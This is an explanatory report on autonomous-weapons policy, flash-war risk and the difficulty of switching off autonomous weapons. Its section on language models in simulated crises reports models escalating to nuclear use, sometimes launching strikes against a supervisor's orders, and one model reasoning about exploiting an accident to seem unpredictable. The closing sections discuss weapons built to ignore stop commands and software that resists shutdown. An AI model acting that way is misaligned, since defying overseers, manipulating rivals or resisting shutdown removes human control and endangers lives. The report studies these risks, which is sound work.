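The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. Previously, the Pentagon only had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. One may still exist, since the targeting doctrine stayed out of the news for about two months, and the law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress, not the public, about changes to the directive.

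When Bloomberg asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. In a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department went further and claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when it has used autonomous capabilities.

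The claim about the directive is wrong. The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input. The claim about AI could well be true of the weapons in service, since an older system such as the Phalanx can fire automatically without AI. But it includes no commitment about future weapons, and the department can decide for itself which decisions are "critical". Earlier in the year, the department had punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop a contractual ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

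### The Pentagon's review process

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons but subjects them to a special review. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

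Before development, these officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that plans exist for realistic testing. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and the legal review. They also check that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

The U.S. Department of Defense exempts many weapons from this senior approval. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment and not at people. In 2023 the department added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. His example was a robot dog that carries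 supplies, has an automatic cannon and wanders near enemy tanks. The dog could fire at the tanks without senior approval, although tanks usually have people inside.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". Competition could do the most damage through this waiver, because a government that thinks it is falling behind can describe almost any weapon as urgent. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, though the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex.

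There is very little public evidence that the review has been used. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, confirmed at a 2022 conference that nobody had yet triggered the complete process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Since the revision, the Pentagon has refused to discuss particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes one senior expert who said that the process had started but wouldn't give details.

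Perhaps no programme had reached the stage that required a review, or every candidate had an exemption or a waiver. The prospect of a review may also have discouraged engineers from proposing reckless designs. Outsiders can't tell whether the directive has stopped any weapons. Congress may know more, since it has ordered annual reports on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

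### A new command and faster approvals

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planning team, called Project Agincourt, wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and meant to put forward a commander by 7 January. The command is still only planned. According to National Law Review, the president can create it himself, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation.

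The command is weaker evidence than its name suggests. Its mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers, and it could do that with drones whose pilots choose every target. The planners have also promised to judge weapons by results, writing in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. That could keep out unreliable weapons, but a drone that does well in combat may still endanger nearby civilians.

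Pressure to shorten checks is easier to document. In late September Hegseth ordered faster approval of defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, so refusing requires more justification than approving. The order may be sensible, because people can also die when a defence arrives too late, and shooting at drones is one of the safer uses of automation. The same deadlines would be much more worrying for weapons that hunt for people.

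The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study on 14 October of how checks work inside some Pentagon AI projects. It surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or support decisions. The GAO compared them with six tenets for responsible AI from a non-binding 2021 Pentagon memo.

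| What the GAO found | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Posts filled in the Pentagon's responsible AI division, as of February | 3 of 10 |

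The six teams that had identified risks may have been the most careful, since every weapon has risks and a team that finds none may not have looked. The four projects whose requirements didn't match the tenets are a worse sign. But ten projects are too few to draw strong conclusions about 300. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

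The staffing figure is the most informative because it covers the whole department. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 and told the GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies. It later agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage, but KJZZ reports that it had not done so by 22 October. The vacancies show that safety work was a low priority while military AI expanded rapidly, but fear of China or Russia may not be the cause, since government offices leave posts empty for many other reasons.

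### China, Russia and Ukraine

Neither China nor Russia seems to have published rules as detailed as Directive 3000.09. In 2018, China told the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they start, so the ban would not have covered most designs. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. The footage of one soldier controlling more than 200 drones shows what China wants others to believe it can do. None of this reveals whether Chinese commanders would let a weapon choose its own targets in a war.

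The best evidence on Russia is the strike on Zaporizhzhia. Russian forces sent drones without antennas, accepting that nobody could correct them in flight, whether or not the software chose the target. They may have done this to defeat Ukrainian jamming, which would be a direct example of military competition pushing a state to give up control. But one small attack is weak evidence of a general policy.

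Ukraine has the strongest motive to delegate, as it is fighting a larger enemy and is short of soldiers. Its official ban on AI in the last stage of an attack is hard to reconcile with former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's account of the strike on Crimea, unless the government made an exception for a test. If it did, Ukraine's policy looks a lot like the American directive with its waiver, as both have a general rule in favour of human control and an exception for urgent need.

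In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. Russia did the same in 2025, and the United States announced a command for them in 2026. Each state may have been responding to the others' moves, or all three may have learned the same lesson from the same battles.

The war also gives some evidence against the prisoner's dilemma argument. For more than four years, both armies have had cheap computers and strong reasons to seek an advantage, yet people still choose the targets in most drone attacks. Either human choice has military value, or software that picks targets isn't yet good enough to replace it. If the software is the obstacle, armies may stop leaving the choice to people when it improves.

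The American government publishes far more than the other three do, and American journalists and auditors uncover more. The United States would therefore look the keenest to delegate even if all four states were moving at the same speed. Chinese and Russian officials can also read about the doctrine and NSPM-11, and may reasonably conclude that the United States intends to delegate.

### Is it an arms race?

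Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" was the wrong term for military AI. In an arms race, rivals build up their forces unusually fast in response to one another, but military spending on AI was then only a small part of defence budgets. Armies also buy better computers for the same reason that companies do. His spending figures are now out of date, but the point about motives still holds. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, describes a growing realisation in the Pentagon that relying on some of the world's most expensive weapons is unsustainable, and gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties. An army that knew this would want cheap drones even if its rivals had none.

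Scharre still worried that the belief in a race could itself lead states to cut corners on testing, and that competition could erode human control. Hegseth's speech is the kind of thing he was worried about.

Commanders also have reasons to want control. They answer for what their weapons do, and a weapon that fires at the wrong target may kill friendly forces, as the Patriots killed allied aircrew in 2003. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about changes to the directive because he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first. In the game, suppose human control is so useful that a state gets 3 for keeping it and 2 for delegating, whatever its rival does. Then restraint is always the better choice, and the state doesn't need to trust its rival.

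This argument is strongest for weapons that work near friendly troops. It is weaker when an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, because the officer has already lost control of it and may prefer that it choose from a short list of targets rather than crash. Politicians and senior officials, not commanders, set the deadlines for reviews and decide how many people work on responsible AI, and they hear more about falling behind China than about skipped tests.

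Some American politicians are trying to preserve human control. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. But the draft doesn't define such judgment, and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing.

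The updated directive should be better evidence than any of the speeches. If the Pentagon drops the senior review for weapons that target people and cites rivals' progress as the reason, it will have given up a check it had thought worth keeping since 2012. If it keeps the review and fills the seven empty posts, the sceptics' account will look more convincing.

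## Could autonomous weapons start a war that no government chose?

Even if two rivals stop requiring human approval for attacks, they will start an unintended war only if a weapon attacks something it shouldn't and the other side retaliates before anyone finds out what went wrong. Some analysts expect AI to cause "flash wars" of this kind, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

The worry about speed dates back to at least 2004, when the German physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote that autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack" if both opponents had them, in a passage quoted in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021). His warning also applies to a government that deliberately strikes first because it fears being too slow, whereas in a flash war the fighting begins before any government has decided to fight.

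### From a radar beam to a battle

Suppose two hostile states patrol a narrow strait with armed drone boats. State A has programmed its boats to treat a fire-control radar, the kind that aims guns and missiles, as the start of an attack and to shoot at its source. State B's boats switch on their fire-control radar whenever an unknown vessel comes within 600 metres, so they are ready if it attacks. One foggy night, one of A's boats comes within 500 metres of one of B's. B's boat switches on its radar and A's boat fires. B's other boats shoot back, and A's other boats join in.

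The battle began because the two navies' rules interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, though every sensor worked and every boat did what its programmers intended. Nobody had compared the rules because each navy kept its own secret. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, argues that nobody could test or truly foresee how two adversaries' autonomous systems would interact at high speed. A battle could also begin with an error, such as software mistaking a flare for a missile launch, or with a third party feeding false signals to one side.

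The first shot also requires that A's boat be allowed to fire without human approval. A sailor who had to approve the shot might have questioned whether B would start a war with a single boat in the fog.

Then B's forces have to reply at machine speed, and what happens next depends largely on what they shoot at. A gun like the Phalanx destroys the incoming missile and then has nothing left to attack. A weapon that fires back at the launcher gives A's other boats a new attack to answer, so the exchange can keep itself going.

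The two presidents may hear about the battle twenty minutes after it ends, each from a navy that believes the other side started it. Engineers might be able to work out what happened from the boats' logs, but they would need days to do it, and neither government would trust the other's copy.

By then the boats have run out of missiles, and the battle becomes a war only if somebody sends more forces. For weapons to fight most of a war before leaders took part, states would have to keep huge numbers of them armed, within range of each other and free to attack important targets. No state is known to do that. A much more plausible outcome is that the boats cause a battle, and each president then concludes that the other has chosen war and chooses it too. The governments would have chosen war, but in response to an attack that neither had ordered.

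### The stock-market crash of 2010

The risk is usually compared to a Wall Street crash. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. According to the first official explanation, which Scharre (2016) recounts in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, an automated program took 20 minutes to complete a large sale that would normally have taken several hours, and high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell far faster than people can, reacted to it and drove prices down.

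Outside researchers and other parts of the government have disputed that account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market with his own algorithms, and a senior official at the futures regulator said he was at least significantly responsible for one of the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre concludes more cautiously that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

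Like these programs, rival armies' weapons would act faster than people could follow, and they would follow rules that their owners kept secret, since an opponent who worked out the rules could exploit them.

But regulators can halt trading on a stock market. After 2010, they introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading if prices drop too quickly, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of them tripped. Scharre points out that no outside authority can pause a war in this way. Two governments could agree on pauses, such as a rule that all boats withdraw after the first shot, but each would have to trust the other's software to follow the rule.

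In other respects, the comparison overstates how easily a flash war could start. Trading programs deal with one another all day, while the weapons of hostile states seldom come within range of each other in peacetime. A new price reaches every trading program almost at once, but a boat 50 kilometres from the battle has to sail there or launch something that takes minutes to arrive. That delay gives people some chance to intervene, though faster weapons would shorten it. The damage from a flash war would, however, be harder to undo. A sunken ship is a lasting loss, whereas share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon and the exchanges cancelled many of the strangest trades.

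### How often would a weapon fire wrongly?

A very small chance of error adds up if the weapons meet often enough. Suppose the two states' weapons come within firing range of each other 1,000 times a day, and each encounter carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrongful shot. The chance of a wrongful shot on any given day is about 1 percent. In 100 days there are 100,000 encounters, and the chance that all of them pass safely is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one wrongful shot is therefore about 63 percent.

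Scharre makes the same point with the Patriot batteries that shot down allied jets in 2003. Investigators estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so two wrongful shootdowns were consistent with a tiny error rate. If there were two million observations, the error rate was one in a million, which would lower the 63 percent to about 10 percent. But people were operating those batteries, so this doesn't tell us how often the software would have fired on its own.

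The danger of war also depends on how likely a wrongful shot is to lead to one. The table shows the chance of at least one war if, as in the original example, one wrongful shot is expected every 100 days.

| Chance that a wrongful shot leads to war | Within 100 days | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 4% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% |

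The same weapons making the same mistakes could make war within ten years almost certain or rather unlikely, depending on the other assumptions. The ten-year column probably overstates the risk, because engineers would fix some faults after the first accident and governments might withdraw the weapons.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes happen independently, which may be too optimistic. Scharre warns that many weapons of the same type could fail simultaneously. A single boat firing by mistake looks like an accident, but thirty doing so along a whole coast within a minute look like an invasion. Encounters would probably also become more frequent in a crisis, when each government is most inclined to believe the worst about the other.

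### How often does a shot become a war?

No one seems to have published a count of how many accidental or unauthorised shots between states have led to wars, so the choice between the table's rows is based on a few famous incidents.

The closest precedent was on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without authorisation from Moscow, killing its pilot. For Washington, this was much like being shot at by an autonomous weapon, since the Soviet government hadn't ordered the attack. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, notes that the shootdown nearly triggered American strikes on air-defence sites in Cuba. President Kennedy decided to wait, and said that the United States should bomb the sites if its planes came under fire again. In 1969 North Korea shot down another American reconnaissance plane, killing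 31 people. The United States mobilised a large force but didn't attack.

In July 1937, Japanese and Chinese troops exchanged fire near the Marco Polo Bridge outside Beijing, and within weeks the two countries were fighting a full-scale war. Historians still disagree about who shot first. Local commanders arranged a truce after the first clashes, but both governments sent reinforcements anyway. Some Japanese officers already wanted to fight, so the shots were more the occasion for the war than its cause.

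These incidents suggest that a single shot seldom leads to war unless a government is already inclined to fight. But in each case, leaders had hours or days to think, and autonomous weapons might take that time away.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research institute, about a future crisis in East Asia in which the United States, China and their neighbours had autonomous forces. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons. In the game, the speed of the weapons led to unintended escalation when systems set to act autonomously used force in an unexpected situation where the people in charge would have held back.

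The players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve. Real governments that did this would be removing human checks at the tensest moment of a crisis.

The game shows that a flash war is conceivable, but not how likely one is. The weapons were imaginary, so people had to decide how the weapons would behave, and a different scenario might have ended peacefully. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios and studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake.

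### Does it help if nobody is on board?

The best argument against the fear of a flash war is that leaders care much less about losing machines than about losing people. If drones do the fighting, a government can accept a loss that would otherwise force it to retaliate.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team played a group of American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and all four people on board had died.

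All three teams that lost a plane with its crew proposed military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the teams would have proposed strikes anyway, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that exactly those three got the crewed plane.

The teams that lost a drone worried about looking weak. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force, but thought bombing Katunia would go too far. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one group agreed. Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. The officers too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't fully explain the difference.

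Real events fit the pattern fairly well. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million American Global Hawk drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the lack of a crew with keeping that incident from starting a broader war, and Donald Trump said at the time that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". Still, Trump had prepared airstrikes on Iranian sites and called them off shortly before they were due, and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

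In the experiment and in these incidents, however, the drones were the targets, whereas in a flash war an autonomous weapon does the shooting. If one of A's boats sinks a warship with 200 sailors aboard, B's leaders are in the same position as the three teams that lost a crew, and it won't comfort them much that the boat that fired had nobody aboard. Uncrewed forces therefore make it easier for leaders to hold back mainly when the weapons have hit only other machines, as in the strait.

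A could apologise and blame the software, and B might welcome the excuse. But a government that had planned the attack would say the same thing, and B would have no quick way to check.

Drones also seem to make clashes more common. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes his view that leaders use force more readily when none of their own people are at risk. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. Suppose crewed patrols lead to one clash a year, with a 1 in 50 chance of war. The yearly risk is then 2 percent. If drones lead to five clashes a year, each with a 1 in 200 chance of war, the yearly risk rises to about 2.5 percent, even though each clash is a quarter as likely to start a war. If the chance per clash were 1 in 500, drones would instead halve the yearly risk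 to about 1 percent.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated attacks on drones could eventually provoke a stronger response. His players were all American and faced a single loss, with no opposing team to make the next move. The drone was also remotely piloted, so he didn't test how a government would react to losing an autonomous weapon. It may well react the same way, since nobody dies in either case.

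### Language models in simulated crises

In other experiments, researchers put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the role of national leaders. These experiments test the kind of advice a decision-support system might give a president, not the software in an attack drone, which recognises objects. They are relevant to a flash war because leaders with only minutes to make sense of a battle may turn to a decision-support system for help.

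In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary nations, while another model worked out the consequences. The available actions ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that every model tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that changes in how the scenario was framed strongly affected them.

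The problem persists in newer models. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 later models. In that study, better reasoning didn't prevent catastrophic choices, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then, without seeing the other's choice, chose an action that could differ from their announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one and told only that player that it was an accident.

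| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons (share of games) | Reached all-out nuclear war (share of games) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and the players sometimes tried to take advantage of them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could exploit this belief. After the unauthorised shot over Cuba, Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev looked for a way out of the crisis. Leaders would find that harder with an AI adviser that treats an accident as an opportunity.

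The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and Payne attributes the other two to accidents, though some of his footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's choices. On his main account, neither accident turned a peaceful situation into a war, because GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a system that advises restraint in a test without time pressure may not do so when missiles are on their way.

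These games are limited evidence about a real crisis, because the models had nothing to lose, no people played the same game for comparison, and a president can ignore an adviser. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that the source of AI escalation is still unknown. The escalation might come from the text the models learned from, their instructions or the rules of the game. If it comes from the rules, a real defence ministry's system could behave quite differently.

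### Why nuclear weapons raise the stakes

A nuclear power deters an attack by making sure that some of its weapons would survive, so that it could strike back. If its leaders believe an enemy could destroy all its weapons at once, they have a reason to use them early in a crisis. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND thought AI could create this belief simply by combining data from more sensors and analysing it faster.

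Small, stealthy or very low-flying autonomous drones are hard to detect, and Sauer argues that they create new possibilities for a surprise attack on nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. The drones wouldn't need nuclear warheads, and fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if the attack would fail. Sauer and Altmann published a longer study of autonomous weapons and strategic stability in 2017.

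A first strike with autonomous weapons would probably fail against a large, well-hidden nuclear force. Suppose a state keeps four missile submarines at sea, and an enemy's underwater drones have an 80 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the drones sink all four 41 percent of the time. Otherwise at least one survives, perhaps with enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Few governments would take that risk. However, the chances might not be independent, because a new sensor that can find one submarine may well find all four. The submarines' owner also can't be sure how good the enemy's sensors are.

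Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb showed that an attack on part of a nuclear force doesn't have to lead to a nuclear strike. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked Russian aircraft, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia didn't respond with one. But Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and could be confident of hitting back. A country with a few dozen warheads at two or three bases might have been much more frightened.

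The more vulnerable a government thinks its weapons are, the less time it has to check an alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He thought it made no sense for the Americans to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered a false alarm from the satellites.

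Even without Petrov's decision, a nuclear war might have been avoided, because his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. But they would have had only minutes to decide, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. A hotline to Washington existed, but as Scharre notes, the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one.

Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it. They could have told it to treat five missiles as a false alarm, if they had thought of it beforehand. But an enemy that learned of the rule would have known how many missiles it could fire without setting off the alarm.

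## Why might an autonomous weapon be hard to switch off?

Stanislav Petrov could stop a false alarm by reporting it as a malfunction, because no Soviet missile had yet left the ground. Once a weapon is in the air and picking targets, stopping it requires a command that reaches it in time and that it obeys. In its explainer, the Future of Life Institute expects designers to deliberately make weapons hard to stop, but people can also lose that ability unintentionally.

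An autonomous weapon may be hard to switch off because its radio link is down or because it does its damage before anyone can react. Its designers may have made it ignore stop commands because an enemy could fake them. The software may also resist shutdown. Only this last problem requires advanced AI. Ordinary drones have flown away from their operators after losing the link, and in 2012 a fairly simple trading program lost its owners a fortune before they could stop it.

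### Aircraft that flew on

An uncrewed aircraft has a "lost link" when it loses contact with its operator. *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017), from the Pentagon information service DSIAC, notes that this isn't uncommon, so makers program a fallback, such as flying home or circling until contact returns. In three well-known American cases, the aircraft flew on instead.

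On 13 September 2009, an armed Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding to its controllers in the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reports that they tried repeatedly to regain control as it headed for Tajikistan. The Air Force then sent an F-15E fighter, which shot the drone down with a missile. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said commanders gave the order only after exhausting every other option. The drone hit a mountainside, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no reports of injured civilians or damaged property.

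In August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy had programmed it to return to base, but a software fault let it fly in the wrong direction. It entered the restricted airspace around Washington and was about 40 miles from the city, a Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operator regained control by switching to another ground station. That took about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter.

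In January 2017, soldiers in Arizona lost contact with a Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, almost immediately after launching it. They searched the area and concluded that it had probably crashed there. CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* reports that a hiker found it nine days later in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, about 600 miles away. Fortune (2017) gives the Shadow's normal range as 77 miles, presumably the reach of its radio. A Shadow can stay up for eight or nine hours, long enough to cover 600 miles at about 70 miles an hour, so this one probably flew until it ran out of fuel. In The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017), Paul Scharre said that a soldier who got lost at the same base would not keep going and wander into Colorado.

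Nobody died in any of these incidents. The Reaper carried weapons but needed a pilot to fire them, so losing the link made it much less dangerous. An autonomous weapon can still attack without a link, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists resistance to jamming as one of the main reasons for the push towards autonomy. If the enemy jams its radio, the weapon can keep attacking, but its owner can't call it off by radio.

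How serious it is to lose control of a weapon depends on what the owner still controls. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at a higher one. In 2009 the Air Force lost control of the Reaper but not of its other aircraft, and it used one of them to shoot the Reaper down. The paper also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The Fire Scout fits this description, since for half an hour neither people nor the helicopter's own software controlled it.

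### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A weapon with a working link may still do most of its damage before anyone uses the link to stop it. Scharre argues that the harm from a malfunction depends on how dangerous the task is and how long people take to correct the fault. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each attack, which gives the operator a chance to notice a fault. In the worst case he describes, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

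A stock market failure in 2012 shows how much damage software can do before people correct it. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had left an unused function in the software that sent out its orders. In late July its staff installed new code incorrectly, which set off the old function on 1 August. The SEC, the American market regulator, found that the software could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

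No enemy was jamming Knight's signals, and its engineers had full access to the computers. But they needed time to work out what had gone wrong, and at one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the legal case, the firm's risk monitor was not connected to the order system, so nothing stopped the orders automatically when they passed a preset limit. If the losses built up evenly, a limit that halted trading after two minutes would have prevented about 95 percent of them.

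A faulty weapon can keep attacking until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Until it runs out, the number of wrongful attacks is roughly its rate of attack multiplied by the time people take to react. If a faulty sentry gun can fire at a new target every ten seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to understand what is happening, it can attack six targets before the supervisor responds. An attack drone that blows itself up can make only one wrongful attack, but a thousand drones launched together with the same fault can make a thousand.

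Armies could use automatic limits of the kind Knight lacked. A gun could pause after three attacks until someone approves more, and a unit could launch 50 drones and check the results before launching others. These limits would work even if a supervisor had plenty of time to intervene but didn't. But an enemy could make the gun pause by sending three cheap decoys.

### Faked orders to stop

If a drone obeys any radio message telling it to stop, an enemy who wants to disable it only has to learn what the message looks like and broadcast it.

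Whether a weapon should obey a stop signal that it can't check depends on how often such signals are genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that obeying a genuine signal is worth 100, because it stops a drone from hitting a hospital, and obeying a forged one is worth −10, because an enemy gun survives. If a share *p* of stop signals are genuine, obeying them all is worth an average of 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) more per signal than ignoring them all. This is positive if *p* is above 10/110, so obeying is better when more than 1 in 11 signals are genuine.

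The values are reversed for an interceptor protecting a crowded ship from a missile. Obeying a forged stop signal loses 100, while obeying a genuine one saves only 10, the price of a wasted interceptor. Obeying is better on average only if more than 10 in 11 stop signals are genuine. In general, the share of genuine signals must exceed the loss from obeying a forgery divided by the sum of that loss and the saving from obeying a genuine signal.

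But the enemy can change *p*. A commander might send one genuine stop order in a month, while an enemy who knew that the drones obeyed stop signals could broadcast forgeries all day. If 999 of every 1,000 stop signals were forged, the drone would do better to ignore them all, even with the values that favour obedience. So the explainer is right that an enemy gives designers a reason to make weapons harder to stop, at least if the weapons can't tell who sent a command.

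Cryptography can solve much of this problem. The operator's computer digitally signs each command with a secret key, and the weapon checks the signature with a matching key that can verify signatures but can't create them. An enemy who captures the weapon therefore can't use its key to forge commands. The operator also numbers the commands, so that the enemy can't record a genuine stop command and replay it the next day. If 1 signal in 1,000 is genuine, and the check accepts every genuine signal but only one forgery in a million, more than 99.9 percent of the accepted signals will be genuine, which is enough to justify obedience with either set of values.

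Armies don't always protect their weapons with encryption. The computer from the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly unencrypted. A spy or a careless officer could also give away the operator's secret key. Still, most weapons that carry a radio can be built to resist enemy interference and still accept their operators' commands, which the explainer's prediction doesn't take into account.

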